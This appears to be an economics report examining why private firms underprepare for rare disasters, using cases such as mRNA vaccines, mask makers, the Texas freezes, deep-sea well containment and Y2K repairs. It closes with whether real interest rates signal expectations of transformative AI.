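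By 2020 Moderna had a tested method and a Massachusetts plant that had cost over $100 million and opened in 2018. The company had a vaccine ready for human testing 63 days after it began work on the virus's genetic sequence. The vaccine was 94% effective in a trial of 30,000 people.

Moderna was much less ready to produce the vaccine in bulk. It had never made more than 100,000 doses of all its products in a year, and Bancel wanted a billion for 2021. The company raised $1.3 billion by selling new shares in May 2020, and BARDA paid $1.7 billion towards its trials. The US government committed $29.2 billion to buying mRNA vaccines from Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech. Private investors had paid for the design and the skills before the pandemic, but for almost none of the mass production.

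Some of those investors did extremely well. Moderna's shares were first sold to the public at $23 in December 2018 and passed $400 in 2021. But the shares traded below $30 for much of 2025, according to *Cancer vaccine win restores Wall Street's faith in Moderna* (Alvarado and Fidler, 2026). Anyone who bought at the start and held on had gained little after almost seven years.

The companies also collected only a small part of what the vaccines were worth. Moderna and Pfizer took in more than $100 billion worldwide from COVID-19 vaccines, according to BMJ Group (2023). Bancel cites an estimate that vaccination was worth $5 trillion to the United States alone. Even if Americans had paid all of the companies' vaccine revenue, they would have paid about 2% of what they gained.

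### mRNA after the 2025 cancellations

In May 2025 the US health department, HHS, cancelled $766 million of contracts with Moderna, mostly for a bird flu vaccine. On 5 August, HHS said it would also end 22 mRNA projects worth nearly $500 million. It let a few final-stage contracts finish, but told the organisation that manages BARDA's venture investments to stop buying stakes in mRNA companies. Private developers therefore lost a source of investment as well as government contracts.

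Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections". That claim is easier to defend for mild infections than for deaths, because protection against mild infections fades within months. Lalani and colleagues cite an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines of all types prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year.

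Marty Makary, then head of the FDA, the drug regulator, gave a different reason in February 2026. According to BioSpace's *FDA's Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026), he said the government still believed in the technology, but that companies had made over $50 billion from it and "can fund their own research".

Moderna could have afforded to replace the cancelled bird flu contracts with its own money. Moderna (2026) reported $8.0 billion in cash and investments at the end of September, more than ten times the contracts' value. But in January 2026, its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, said that the company didn't plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials, and he blamed growing opposition to vaccines among American officials, according to Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026). Moderna's research spending in the third quarter was 27% lower than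 a year earlier, mainly because late-stage studies of infectious diseases had finished or were winding down. In September it raised another $2.6 billion, which it plans to use for cancer treatments and future debts.

Moderna was also less able to afford unprofitable work than one would expect from its cash holdings. El Español's *Moderna logra su primer beneficio trimestral desde 2024 y eleva previsiones* (2026) reports a loss of $1.96 billion over the first nine months of 2026, though a legal settlement accounted for almost half of it.

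Work on the bird flu vaccine continued with help from CEPI, which offered up to $54.3 million in December 2025, about 7% of the cancelled sum. A trial of roughly 4,000 adults began in April 2026, and its main phase should end in January 2027, according to Ta Nea's *Παγκόσμια δοκιμή για το πρώτο mRNA εμβόλιο πανδημικής γρίπης των πτηνών* (2026). In return, Moderna agreed that 20% of its capacity to make the vaccine would be reserved for poorer countries in a pandemic. CEPI depends heavily on governments, and in September 2026 it announced pledges of $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom for its next five-year plan (CEPI, 2026).

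Some of Moderna's commercial work still helps it prepare for a pandemic. The FDA approved its seasonal flu vaccine in August 2026, and the company plans to use data from that vaccine's trials to support its application for a bird flu vaccine. Long-term contracts with the British, Canadian and Australian governments also give its factories regular work, though that money is public too.

Venture investors moved away from mRNA vaccines more sharply. Pharmaceutical Technology's *Venture financing for mRNA-based vaccines declines 82% in 2025 YTD* (2025) reports that they invested $510 million in 2023 but only $90 million in 2025 by the time it was published in October. The 82% in the title compares a full year with part of one. If investors had continued at the same pace through December, the fall would have been about 76%.

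The cancellations can't explain all of this, because venture funding for all mRNA drugs had already fallen by more than half in 2024. That total recovered slightly in 2025, but vaccine funding stayed low. The largest deal after the August announcement was $153 million for Strand Therapeutics, whose main drug is for solid tumours.

Public shareholders have the same preference. On 19 August 2026, good results for an mRNA cancer vaccine added $45 billion to Moderna's market value in one day. Income from the vaccine may keep mRNA experts employed, which would help in a pandemic. But Moderna makes this vaccine individually for each patient, so the plants that produce it may not be easy to switch to making a billion identical doses.

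### Mask makers after the 2009 flu pandemic

Prestige Ameritech, a small company in Texas, was one of the last large makers of medical masks in the United States. Its co-owner Mike Bowen spent years warning officials that American hospitals relied too heavily on imports. During the 2009 flu pandemic, hospitals that usually bought cheaper foreign masks turned to his company, which built more machines and hired about 150 people. When the pandemic ended, the hospitals went back to imports. Bowen told a House subcommittee in May 2020 that he had to lay off those workers and that the company nearly went bankrupt.

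Prestige had stored four production lines for N95 masks, which filter out fine particles. On 22 January 2020, Bowen emailed HHS to say that he could restart them in an emergency, though it would be difficult and expensive. The lines could have made about 1.7 million masks a week, so ten weeks of production would have exceeded the roughly 12 million usable N95s in the federal stockpile. The emails became public in a complaint by Rick Bright, the former head of BARDA.

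HHS did not accept the offer. In April FEMA ordered a million masks a month for a year, at 79 cents each, which Prestige could supply without the stored lines. Bowen would not expand again without long-term customers. The government had also failed to restock its own reserve after the 2009 pandemic, when it handed out about 85 million N95s and never replaced most of them.

3M, a much larger manufacturer, fared better. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, it added mask production lines that it normally left idle. It started them in January 2020 and within about two months had doubled its worldwide output to nearly 100 million N95s a month. 3M could spread the cost of a few idle machines over its large, steady sales to builders and factories, whereas Prestige depended on hospitals that chose mostly on price.

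Even 3M's extra lines fell far short of what a severe pandemic requires. HHS had estimated that the United States alone might need 3.5 billion N95s, about three years of 3M's doubled output. New American mask makers opened in 2020, but many were laying off workers by mid-2021 as cheap imports returned.

### Texas power and gas between two freezes

In February 2011, a freeze disabled 210 generating units on the main Texas grid and led to blackouts for 3.2 million customers. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and NERC, which oversees grid reliability, found that many of the same problems had occurred in a 1989 freeze. They recommended better protection for power plants and gas wells, but Texas did not require it.

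Texas relied mainly on prices instead. Its market pays generators for the electricity they sell, with no separate payment for being available. Wholesale electricity ordinarily sells for a few tens of dollars per megawatt-hour, but regulators raised the maximum price from $3,000 in 2011 to $9,000 in 2015 to reward plants that run during shortages.

Suppose a 100-megawatt plant could sell power at $9,000 for 80 hours during a severe freeze:

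revenue = 100 × 80 × $9,000 = $72 million

If the owner thinks such a freeze has a 5% chance each year, protection that guarantees the plant will run is worth up to $3.6 million a year. But the incentive depends on what other companies do. If the plant burns gas and its supplier's wells have a 50% chance of freezing, the protection is worth only half as much. If most other owners also protect their plants, there may be no shortage, and the price may never reach $9,000.

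In February 2021, the next severe freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million people in Texas, some of them for days. The state health department counted 246 deaths. Wholesale electricity prices stayed at or near $9,000 per megawatt-hour for more than three days, but plants that had frozen or run out of fuel couldn't produce more power.

A second federal inquiry found that frozen equipment caused 44% of the generator failures across Texas and neighbouring regions, and fuel problems caused another 31%. In 81% of the freezing failures, the temperature was above the minimum at which the owner had said the unit could operate, so some owners may have believed they were ready. Utilities made the fuel shortage worse by cutting power to gas facilities that nobody had registered as essential.

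The high prices rewarded companies that could still deliver. The pipeline company Energy Transfer gained about $2.4 billion from the storm. The power company Vistra estimated its loss at $1.6 billion, partly because it couldn't get enough gas, and the electricity cooperative Brazos filed for bankruptcy. Households that lost heat or relatives had no part in these trades. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited total damage estimates of $80 billion to $130 billion, compared with $20,000 to $50,000 to protect one gas well.

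Texas required winter protection later in 2021. The grid operator did not order blackouts during the freezes of December 2022 and January 2024, which is encouraging, but neither freeze was as long and severe as the 2021 storm.

### Equipment to seal deep-sea oil wells

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and left BP's well leaking about 1,500 metres below the surface. An offshore Mexican well, Ixtoc 1, had already leaked for more than nine months in 1979 and 1980. But the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 spill found that neither BP nor the rest of the industry had equipment ready to contain a leak at that depth. BP had to design and build much of the equipment during the emergency, and took 87 days to stop the leak.

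BP later put its total costs at about $65 billion. Containment equipment that cost $1 billion and halved those costs would have been worth buying if the chance of such a spill over the equipment's life was above about 3%. Oil companies may have thought the chance was much lower. They also might not have expected to pay so much, because federal law capped liability for most economic damage at $75 million unless a company was grossly negligent or had broken safety rules.

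In July 2010, within a week of BP stopping the leak, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell committed $1 billion to a shared containment system. The first version was ready in February 2011. It includes a capping stack, which is a heavy set of valves that ships lower onto a leaking well to close it. It also has pipes that can carry oil to the surface if closing the well is unsafe. A later version can handle 100,000 barrels a day, more than the government's highest estimate of the flow from BP's well.

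A group of smaller companies found a cheaper solution. They arranged to use the contractor Helix's ships, which had worked on the 2010 spill and could do ordinary jobs between emergencies.

The companies had another strong reason to pay. From November 2010, the US government required anyone who wanted to drill in deep water to show they had access to containment equipment. BP had been paying about $500,000 a day to rent the Deepwater Horizon. If ten companies share a $1 billion system equally, each pays $100 million, or about 200 days' rent on one idle rig at that rate. A company with several rigs waiting for permits could quickly recover its share even if no well ever leaked again.

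Companies have deployed the capping stacks in exercises, including one in 2012 at a depth of about 2,100 metres, but no deep-water blowout in the Gulf is known to have tested them. An exercise can show that a crew can find the equipment and lower it into place, but not that a damaged well would survive the pressure once the valves closed.

### Year 2000 computer repairs

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. A bank might calculate interest for minus 99 years, or a factory's maintenance system might shut down equipment that seemed long overdue for inspection. Programmers had known about the problem for decades, and it became widely known in the 1990s.

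Companies knew when the year 2000 computer problem would arrive, which they could not know for a freeze or a pandemic, and they could test for it. They could set the clock on a test system to 31 December 1999, let it run past midnight and repair whatever failed. They also knew that a failure would disrupt their own billing, payroll and production, so they would get most of the benefit of the repairs they paid for.

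In 1999, the US Commerce Department estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem between 1995 and 2001. The federal government's share was under $10 billion, and businesses paid most of the rest. Regulators pushed businesses to prepare by checking banks' progress and requiring public companies to tell shareholders about their preparations. In 1998, Congress also gave companies some protection from lawsuits over information they shared about the problem, which made it easier to ask suppliers whether their systems worked.

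Few serious failures followed. The United States lost some data from intelligence satellites for several days, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, gave 154 pregnant women wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. A US Senate special committee concluded in February 2000 that the country had avoided a crisis and the spending was justified.

Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy and Russia had spent far less than the United States and also escaped serious trouble. That is good evidence that some American spending was unnecessary, but weaker evidence that most of it was, because those countries relied less on old computer systems and could use fixes that software companies had already developed for American customers.

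The $100 billion was about 1% of one year's American output. It would have paid for itself if it prevented a disruption that cut output by 10% for about five weeks. Nobody can say whether such a disruption would have happened without the spending, but many companies also got newer, better computers from it.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who saw the risk | Who paid | What stood ready | How it performed | Did the payers gain? |
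|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRNA vaccines | Public agencies, charities and some company scientists | Mostly private investors, for other diseases | A tested method, trained staff and a small plant | Ready for human testing in 63 days, but needed public money for mass production | Yes, if they sold in time |
| Masks | Prestige Ameritech and 3M | The manufacturers | Stored or idle production lines | Prestige's stored lines stayed idle; 3M doubled its output | Prestige lost on its 2009 expansion; 3M gained sales |
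| Texas power and gas | Federal investigators, after 2011 | Plant and well owners, but too little | Partly protected plants and wells | Widespread failure in 2021 | Some that could deliver gained; others lost heavily |
| Oil-well containment | Investigators and companies, after earlier blowouts | Nobody on this scale before 2010; oil companies afterwards | Shared valves, pipes and ships from 2011 | Worked in exercises | Yes, through permission to drill |
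| Year 2000 repairs | Programmers, then almost everyone | Mostly the businesses at risk | Repaired and tested systems | Few serious failures | Probably, though some overspent |

The more successful preparations were usually useful even without a disaster. Moderna's investors hoped for cancer drugs, 3M had industrial customers, and the oil companies needed permits. Prestige's extra machines, by contrast, earned nothing once the hospitals left. However, relying on everyday income leads investors to choose capacity that suits the everyday product. In 2020, Moderna had a flexible method but could make only a tiny fraction of the doses the world needed.

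Companies also prepared better when they would bear the losses themselves. Businesses repaired their computers to protect their own operations, while households bore most of the damage from the Texas blackouts. But having a lot to lose was not enough, since Vistra and BP both lost billions and BP had no suitable equipment ready. A fixed deadline or a permit rule made it much harder to put off spending.

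Texas shows most clearly that a high price during a disaster may not be enough to make companies prepare for it. Owners of gas-fired power plants needed working gas wells, but the $9,000 electricity price did not oblige gas companies to protect the wells. Year 2000 computer repairs also depended on other companies, but customers and regulators demanded evidence of readiness in advance.

These cases can't show which feature matters most, because several occurred together. The year 2000 problem had a known date, close attention from regulators, and losses that would have fallen on those paying for the fix. It also needed fixing only once. Masks, vaccines and winter protection need money every year, even after ten years without a disaster, when the people who remember the last one may have left the company.

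## Why do private incentives to prepare fail?

Mike Bowen, the Texas mask maker, understood the danger of a shortage, but his company would have had to pay for extra machines that mostly benefited hospitals and patients. Other companies ignore harm they could never afford to pay for, count on a government rescue, or have investors who lose patience. Some people forget the danger. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

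### Benefits the owner can't collect

Disasters make medicine and electricity far more valuable, but sellers often can't charge what they are worth. During the anthrax attacks of October 2001, the US health secretary threatened to override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro. Bayer then agreed to sell the government 100 million tablets at 95 cents each instead of $1.77. The deal saved public money but gave other drug companies a reason to expect the same treatment. Governments sometimes take goods outright, as France did with masks in March 2020. Texas cut its maximum electricity price from $9,000 to $5,000 after the 2021 freeze, which protects customers but lowers what a power plant can earn by running through the next freeze.

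Much of the benefit of preparing also goes to people who don't pay for it. A vaccine factory that ends a lockdown a month early helps restaurants across the country, but its owner can't charge them for that help.

Fear of a price cap can stop a company from building a plant, even when any emergency is years away. The owner of the standby plant needs to collect $7.5 billion per emergency to break even. Suppose she could collect $10 billion at free prices but sees a 50% chance that the government will hold her to $3 billion. She expects $6.5 billion on average, so she doesn't build. A government promise not to cap prices may not persuade her, because once the plant exists, officials can break the promise and still get the vaccine.

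An advance purchase commitment is a contract, signed before a product is needed, to buy it at an agreed price. If the government signed a contract for $8 billion per emergency, and the owner trusted it, she would build. In 2009, several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to subsidise pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Companies developed three vaccines, and about ten years later more than 150 million children had received them. But children need these vaccines every year, so the companies could count on regular sales. A company that gets paid only in a pandemic might wait 50 years, and the payment it needs depends heavily on how likely it thinks a pandemic is. If the owner put the yearly chance at 1% instead of 2%, she would need $15 billion per emergency instead of $7.5 billion.

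Governments can avoid this by paying for capacity whether or not it is used. In the standby example, $150 million a year would cover construction and upkeep even if no emergency came. The government then has to judge the probability of an emergency, but an error matters much less to society than to the owner.

An owner who is paid every year to keep a plant ready may still have a plant that doesn't work when it is needed. In 2012, the US government hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep vaccine capacity ready in Baltimore. When the company made COVID-19 vaccines there in 2021, it contaminated up to 15 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and production stopped for months. Penalties can help, but they don't guarantee that a plant will work. PJM, which runs the power grid in much of the eastern United States, pays power plants to be available and fines those that fail. Nearly a quarter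 of its capacity still failed in the freeze of December 2022, though PJM had enough spare capacity to avoid ordering blackouts.

### Harm larger than a company's assets

A company that causes a catastrophe may have too little money to pay for the harm. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) explains how this weakens the threat of a lawsuit. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm can lose only $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives her no financial reason to be careful.

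Suppose a chemical plant has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would do $10 billion of harm. A safety system that costs $5 million a year would halve that chance, preventing an expected $100 million of harm a year. The system's value to the owner depends on her assets and on the law. Under strict liability, she must pay for any accident, however careful she was. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she failed to take reasonable care, which here means installing the system.

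| Owner's assets | Yearly value of the system to her, strict liability | Yearly value to her, negligence rule |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| $300 million | $3 million | $6 million |
| $500 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $200 million |

An owner with $300 million would install the system under the negligence rule, because installing it would free her from all liability, but not under strict liability, where it would only halve her chance of having to pay.

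Even with the system, the plant does an average of $100 million of harm a year. Under the negligence rule, a careful owner pays for none of it, so she may run a plant that does more harm than good. Strict liability would make her pay for that harm, but only up to the value of her assets. An owner with $300 million would pay an average of $3 million a year. Stricter liability is therefore a weak remedy for catastrophes that would bankrupt the company anyway.

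Compulsory insurance can make a company pay in advance for harm beyond its assets. Few companies would buy full cover voluntarily. Shavell points out that in the $30,000 example, 70% of the premium would cover losses the buyer would never have had to pay herself.

In 2001, Texas began requiring oil and gas drillers to insure against damage beyond their own assets. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) found that small companies did substantially less environmental damage after the change and produced less oil and gas. Most of that production moved to larger companies with better records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that small drillers' violations of water-protection rules fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations hardly changed. This fits the theory well, because large drillers already had enough of their own money at risk. The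 small drillers with the worst records left the market.

Such requirements work only if they are large enough. Texas also collects a bond from each oil company, based on its number of wells, to pay for sealing any it abandons. But a campaigner interviewed for the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* expects taxpayers to bear much of the cost after a wave of bankruptcies.

Compulsory insurance can also make a company less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that it encourages care when insurers can observe that care and discourages it when they can't. He imagines an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. If the insurer can't tell how well the utility trains its staff, the utility can save money by cutting training without raising its premium. Without insurance,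 it would at least have its own $200 million at stake.

Insurers don't have enough capital to fully cover the largest disasters, so a law requiring full cover would in effect ban the activities that could cause them. A requirement to hold enough assets would similarly exclude a company that could easily pay $100,000 a year for the average harm it causes but doesn't have the $2 million that one accident might cost. Safety rules don't depend on a company's wealth, but regulators have to know which precautions work.

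### Rescues that people expect

A bank's shareholders have less reason to protect it from a crisis if they expect the government to rescue the banks. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) found signs of this expectation in option prices from the 2008 crisis. It compared the cost of put options on many individual financial companies with the cost of one put on an index of the same companies.

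Suppose two banks each have shares trading at $100. An investor can buy a put on each bank with a strike of $70, or one put on the pair with a strike of $140.

| Outcome | Separate puts pay | Put on the pair pays |
|---|---|---|
| One bank falls to $40, the other stays at $100 | $30 | $0 |
| Both fall to $40 | $60 | $60 |
| Both would fall to $40, but a rescue stops them at $65 | $10 | $10 |

The separate puts should cost more because they also pay when one bank fails alone. An expected rescue lowers the price of the put on the pair more than the prices of the separate puts, because the put on the pair is useful only when both banks are in trouble.

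In March 2009, the separate puts cost 69% more than the index put, a gap of 12.4 cents per dollar of shares insured. Between 2003 and 2007, the gap had never exceeded 3.3 cents. If investors hadn't expected a rescue, the gap should have narrowed in the crisis, because bank shares were rising and falling together much more than usual. Greater fear can't explain the gap, because frightened investors would pay more for the index put, which protects against a collapse of the whole sector.

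After adjusting for changes in risk, Kelly and colleagues also found that the gap widened by an average of 31% in the five days after government announcements that made a rescue more likely, and narrowed by 38% after those that made one less likely. No such gap opened when technology shares crashed by a similar amount in 2000 to 2002. Together, these findings are strong evidence that investors expected a rescue.

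The size of the effect is less certain because estimating it requires a model. Kelly and colleagues estimate that the expected rescue reduced the price of index protection by 73% during the crisis and was worth an average of $282 billion to shareholders. Expecting a rescue gives investors less reason to worry about a collapse and lets banks raise money more cheaply by selling shares. But Kelly and colleagues did not measure whether banks took fewer precautions as a result.

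Since the crisis, new rules have aimed to make shareholders and lenders bear more of a failing bank's losses. Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, found that investors became less confident of a bailout for the largest American banks. After allowing for the risk of failure, these banks paid roughly 170% more to borrow from professional lenders than before the crisis. But the government may still find it hard to let people lose money in a panic. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, the government protected every depositor, including those with more than the insurance limit, but not the shareholders.

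### Investors who are right too early

Someone who prepares for a rare disaster usually looks wrong for years. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) describes how this affects investors who manage other people's money.

Suppose a fund puts all its clients' $100 million into an asset that costs 80 cents and will certainly be worth $1 later. Other investors panic, and the price falls to 60 cents. The fund is now worth $75 million, although its expected return from here has risen from 25% to 67%. The clients don't understand the strategy and see only the loss. In the model, the amount left for the fund to invest is:

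money left = starting money − a × loss

If *a* is 1, clients neither add nor withdraw money. If *a* is 2, they withdraw another $25 million, and the fund has to sell when the asset is cheapest. The clients may be acting sensibly, since a loss is some evidence of a bad manager. Managers who fear such withdrawals invest less in the first place, so they do less to correct the price.

In the model, the price is certain to recover, whereas a disaster may not come at all, so clients have even less evidence by which to judge a manager who buys protection. If the chance of a disaster is 2% each year, there is an 82% chance that a decade will pass without one. A client who initially thought yearly chances of 2% and 0.1% were equally plausible should still put about 45% on the higher figure after such a decade. Ten quiet years are therefore only weak evidence that buying protection was a mistake.

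The experience of CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, shows how hard it is to judge whether protection against a market crash is worth keeping. The fund hired two firms to provide it. According to Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge*, the protection cost about $140 million in the year to June 2019. CalPERS gave notice to one firm, Universa, that October and had closed the position by January 2020. Advisor Perspectives' *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020) reports that Universa's position would have paid more than $1 billion in the crash a few weeks later. CalPERS kept the other firm's protection until the end of March.

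The missed payout doesn't prove that CalPERS made a mistake. In Institutional Investor's *Nation's Largest Pension Fund Stopped Paying for Crash Insurance in January*, its chief investment officer, Ben Meng, said the protection was expensive and hard to expand, and warned against judging a decision by recent results. Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb's* reports his claim that the alternatives offset $11 billion of losses. At the 2019 price, $1 billion would have paid for about seven years of both firms' protection. If Meng expected such a crash much less often than once every seven years, cancelling was defensible.

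Funds can reduce the pressure by making clients commit their money for several years, but few clients will commit it for as long as the gap between rare disasters. A company that owns a standby factory has the same problem, because its shareholders may change several times before anyone needs the factory.

### Dangers people haven't experienced

People often buy protection just after a disaster and drop it a few years later. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, measured this in the American flood insurance market, where homeowners decide each year whether to buy. He compared the number of policies in each community before and after 643 large floods. The share of people with insurance rose by as much as 9% in flooded communities, then declined steadily until the effect was no longer detectable after nine years.

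Changes in price can't explain why more people buy insurance after a flood, because the government sets the premiums and a flood hardly affects them. A flood also adds little information about the risk, since most communities already have decades of flood records and detailed maps. In communities that were not flooded but shared a television market with a flooded one, insurance take-up rose by about a third as much. It rose by the same amount whether or not the two places had similar flood histories, so viewers seem to have reacted to the news without considering how relevant it was to them.

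Gallagher can't tell how much of the decline comes from people forgetting and how much from new residents replacing those who remember. The effect faded faster in growing communities, which suggests that new residents account for some of it. Either way, most floods would arrive after the extra insurance had gone. If floods strike at random with a 2% chance each year, there is only a 17% chance that the next one will come within nine years of the last.

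Even at its peak, the rise in flood coverage is small. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed American properties have no flood insurance. If 30 of every 100 exposed homes are insured, a 9% rise would bring that to about 33.

Some uninsured owners may have thought carefully about the risk and decided against flood insurance because it costs most owners 30% to 40% more than their expected losses. *Understanding the Role of Home Equity in Flood Insurance Demand*, a 2024 working paper, finds that borrowers who own little of their home's value also have less reason to insure it. If a flood destroys the house, much of the loss falls on the lender, as in the judgment-proof problem. But neither explanation accounts for the jump in insurance after a flood that people saw only on television.

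In *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation and Financial Fragility*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2012) model investors who want safe investments but ignore some unlikely risks, and banks that sell them investments that only look safe. Suppose a pool of loans will repay $100 million in normal times, $90 million in a mild slump and $60 million in a severe one. If everyone ignores the severe slump, the bank can sell $90 million of claims as safe, although only $60 million of them are. When investors recognise the danger, they all try to sell the other $30 million at once.

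*Neglected Risks*, a later model by Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, suggests why this recognition can come so suddenly. In the model, a run of good news persuades investors that times are good. A little bad news doesn't change their minds, but enough of it changes their beliefs radically. Both models describe how neglect could produce a crisis, but they are not evidence that neglect caused the 2008 crisis. Investors may instead have noticed the risk and expected a rescue.

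One remedy is to sell protection in multi-year contracts. Gallagher suggests that these, or automatic renewal, could preserve the higher level of insurance that follows a flood. However, some frightened buyers may commit to more cover than they need. Such contracts also can't help with a disaster that nobody has yet experienced.

### Public provision

A government can build the standby plant itself. It doesn't have to sell vaccines at a profit, and it can tax everyone the plant would protect. Public provision therefore solves the problem of uncaptured benefits more directly than a contract does.

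But voters and officials forget disasters too. The US government failed to refill its mask stockpile after 2009. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded presidents' parties for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. An elected government may therefore wait until a disaster to spend, for much the same reason as a company with impatient shareholders. A long-term contract or a dedicated fund makes the money harder to cut in a quiet year, though a later government can usually still cut it.

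### Does government action weaken private preparation?

Government contributes to some of the failures above. Price caps reduce what owners can collect, limits on liability shift losses to victims, and rescues reduce the losses that investors fear. Someone who distrusts public preparation could reasonably ask whether companies would prepare more if governments cut back on such interventions.

Flood aid provides a fairly direct test of whether government help discourages private preparation. *Flood risk and the U.S. housing market* notes that many households may wrongly expect the government to give them enough help after a flood. Carolyn Kousky, Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky found in 2018 that federal grants to flood victims in Florida reduced the average amount of cover people bought the next year, but not the share of people who bought it. Federal disaster loans did not reduce the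 average amount. Grants therefore weakened preparation, but they don't explain why so many people have no insurance at all.

Gallagher's results support the same conclusion. Federal disaster aid was available after every flood he studied, yet more people bought insurance afterwards. Part of the increase may come from a federal rule that requires some aid recipients to buy insurance, but that rule can't explain the increase in places where people only saw the flood on television.

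History also suggests that public programmes did not drive out a healthy private market. For most of the twentieth century, Americans couldn't buy flood insurance, and the federal programme began in 1968 because of that gap. Insurers stopped covering terrorism before Congress intervened, and they excluded viruses when there was no public pandemic insurance to replace their cover.

If public money had been displacing private investment in pandemic vaccines, private investment should have grown after officials cancelled mRNA contracts in 2025. It didn't, although Moderna could have afforded to replace the lost funding. This isn't a clean test, because the same officials were also discouraging the use of these vaccines, which may have deterred investors.

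The objection is strongest for banks, where the expectation of a rescue greatly lowered the price of protection and borrowing costs rose as that expectation faded. It is much weaker for vaccine plants and flood insurance. Ending rescues can restore the incentive they removed, but the owner of a vaccine factory still couldn't charge everyone who benefits from a shorter pandemic.

### When to expect private preparation

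The checklist starts with who bears the losses and who can pay for them, then adds the other conditions that make private preparation likely. Not all of these conditions are essential. For example, regular income can make up for impatient investors or disagreement about the probability of a disaster.

| Condition | Remedy if it is missing | Main limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Those who could prepare would bear most of the harm | Strict liability | Fails when the harm exceeds their assets |
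| They could afford to pay for that harm | Compulsory insurance or safety rules | Insurers or regulators must be able to judge precautions |
| The owner can collect enough in an emergency | Advance purchase commitment | Pays nothing if the emergency never comes |
| The capacity earns money in ordinary years | Yearly payment for capacity | The capacity may not work when needed |
| Nobody expects a rescue | Rules that make shareholders and lenders lose first | Governments may break them in a panic |
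| Investors can wait through long quiet periods | Long-term funding | Few will commit for decades |
| People have recent experience or take records seriously | Multi-year contracts | No help with an unprecedented disaster |
| Someone can test the capacity beforehand | Inspections, exercises and penalties | An exercise may be milder than the disaster |

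## Do market prices anticipate transformative AI?

Transformative AI means AI that would make economic growth many times faster or cause an existential catastrophe. A contract on human extinction could never pay its buyer, so some economists try to infer beliefs about AI from prices that people set for other reasons. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the real interest rate on long-term government bonds is the clearest signal of these beliefs.

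### The interest-rate argument

Someone who expects to be ten times richer in a few years has little reason to save now, and neither does someone who expects to be dead. If enough people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract money. Long-term real interest rates should therefore rise whether investors expect AI to go well or badly. In the simplest version of the model:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth + yearly chance of extinction

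Impatience is how much people prefer to consume this year rather than next, leaving aside the risk of death. The table assumes it is 1%. Growth means growth in consumption per person. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, also determines how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer.

| What investors expect | Rate if γ = 1 | Rate if γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no risk of extinction | 3% | 5% |
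| 2% growth, 5% yearly chance of extinction | 8% | 10% |
| 30% growth, no risk of extinction | 31% | 61% |

Chow and colleagues use growth of more than 30% a year as their benchmark for an AI boom. If γ is 1, the prospect of such growth would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. Real rates in their data never went above 5%.

They tested whether real interest rates rise with expected growth by comparing the rates with professional forecasts from a survey that covers 89 countries. Where they could, they used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by 1 percentage point, the ten-year real rate typically rose by 0.2 to 1 points, averaging 0.53. At that average, 28 extra points of growth would still add about 15 points to the rate.

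That extends the relationship far beyond the data, because Chow and colleagues excluded cases where the growth forecast changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys. Changes in forecasts explained at most 10% of the variation in rate changes, and the correlation doesn't show that growth expectations caused the rate changes.

For extinction, the best evidence comes from people who learned something about their own lifespan. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Fear of nuclear war is a closer comparison, but the evidence is unclear. In the blog post that first set out the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish cite research in which people who feared nuclear war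 saved less. In their later paper, they report that most of the studies they cite found the opposite.

### Real interest rates from 2022 to 2026

The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March 2022 and 1.6% at the end of the year. In autumn 2021, Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a rate of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not see a high probability of transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, and decisively rejected the idea that it would arrive within ten. If investors were wrong, the mispricing in US government bonds alone was worth at least $1 trillion to anyone who could exploit it.

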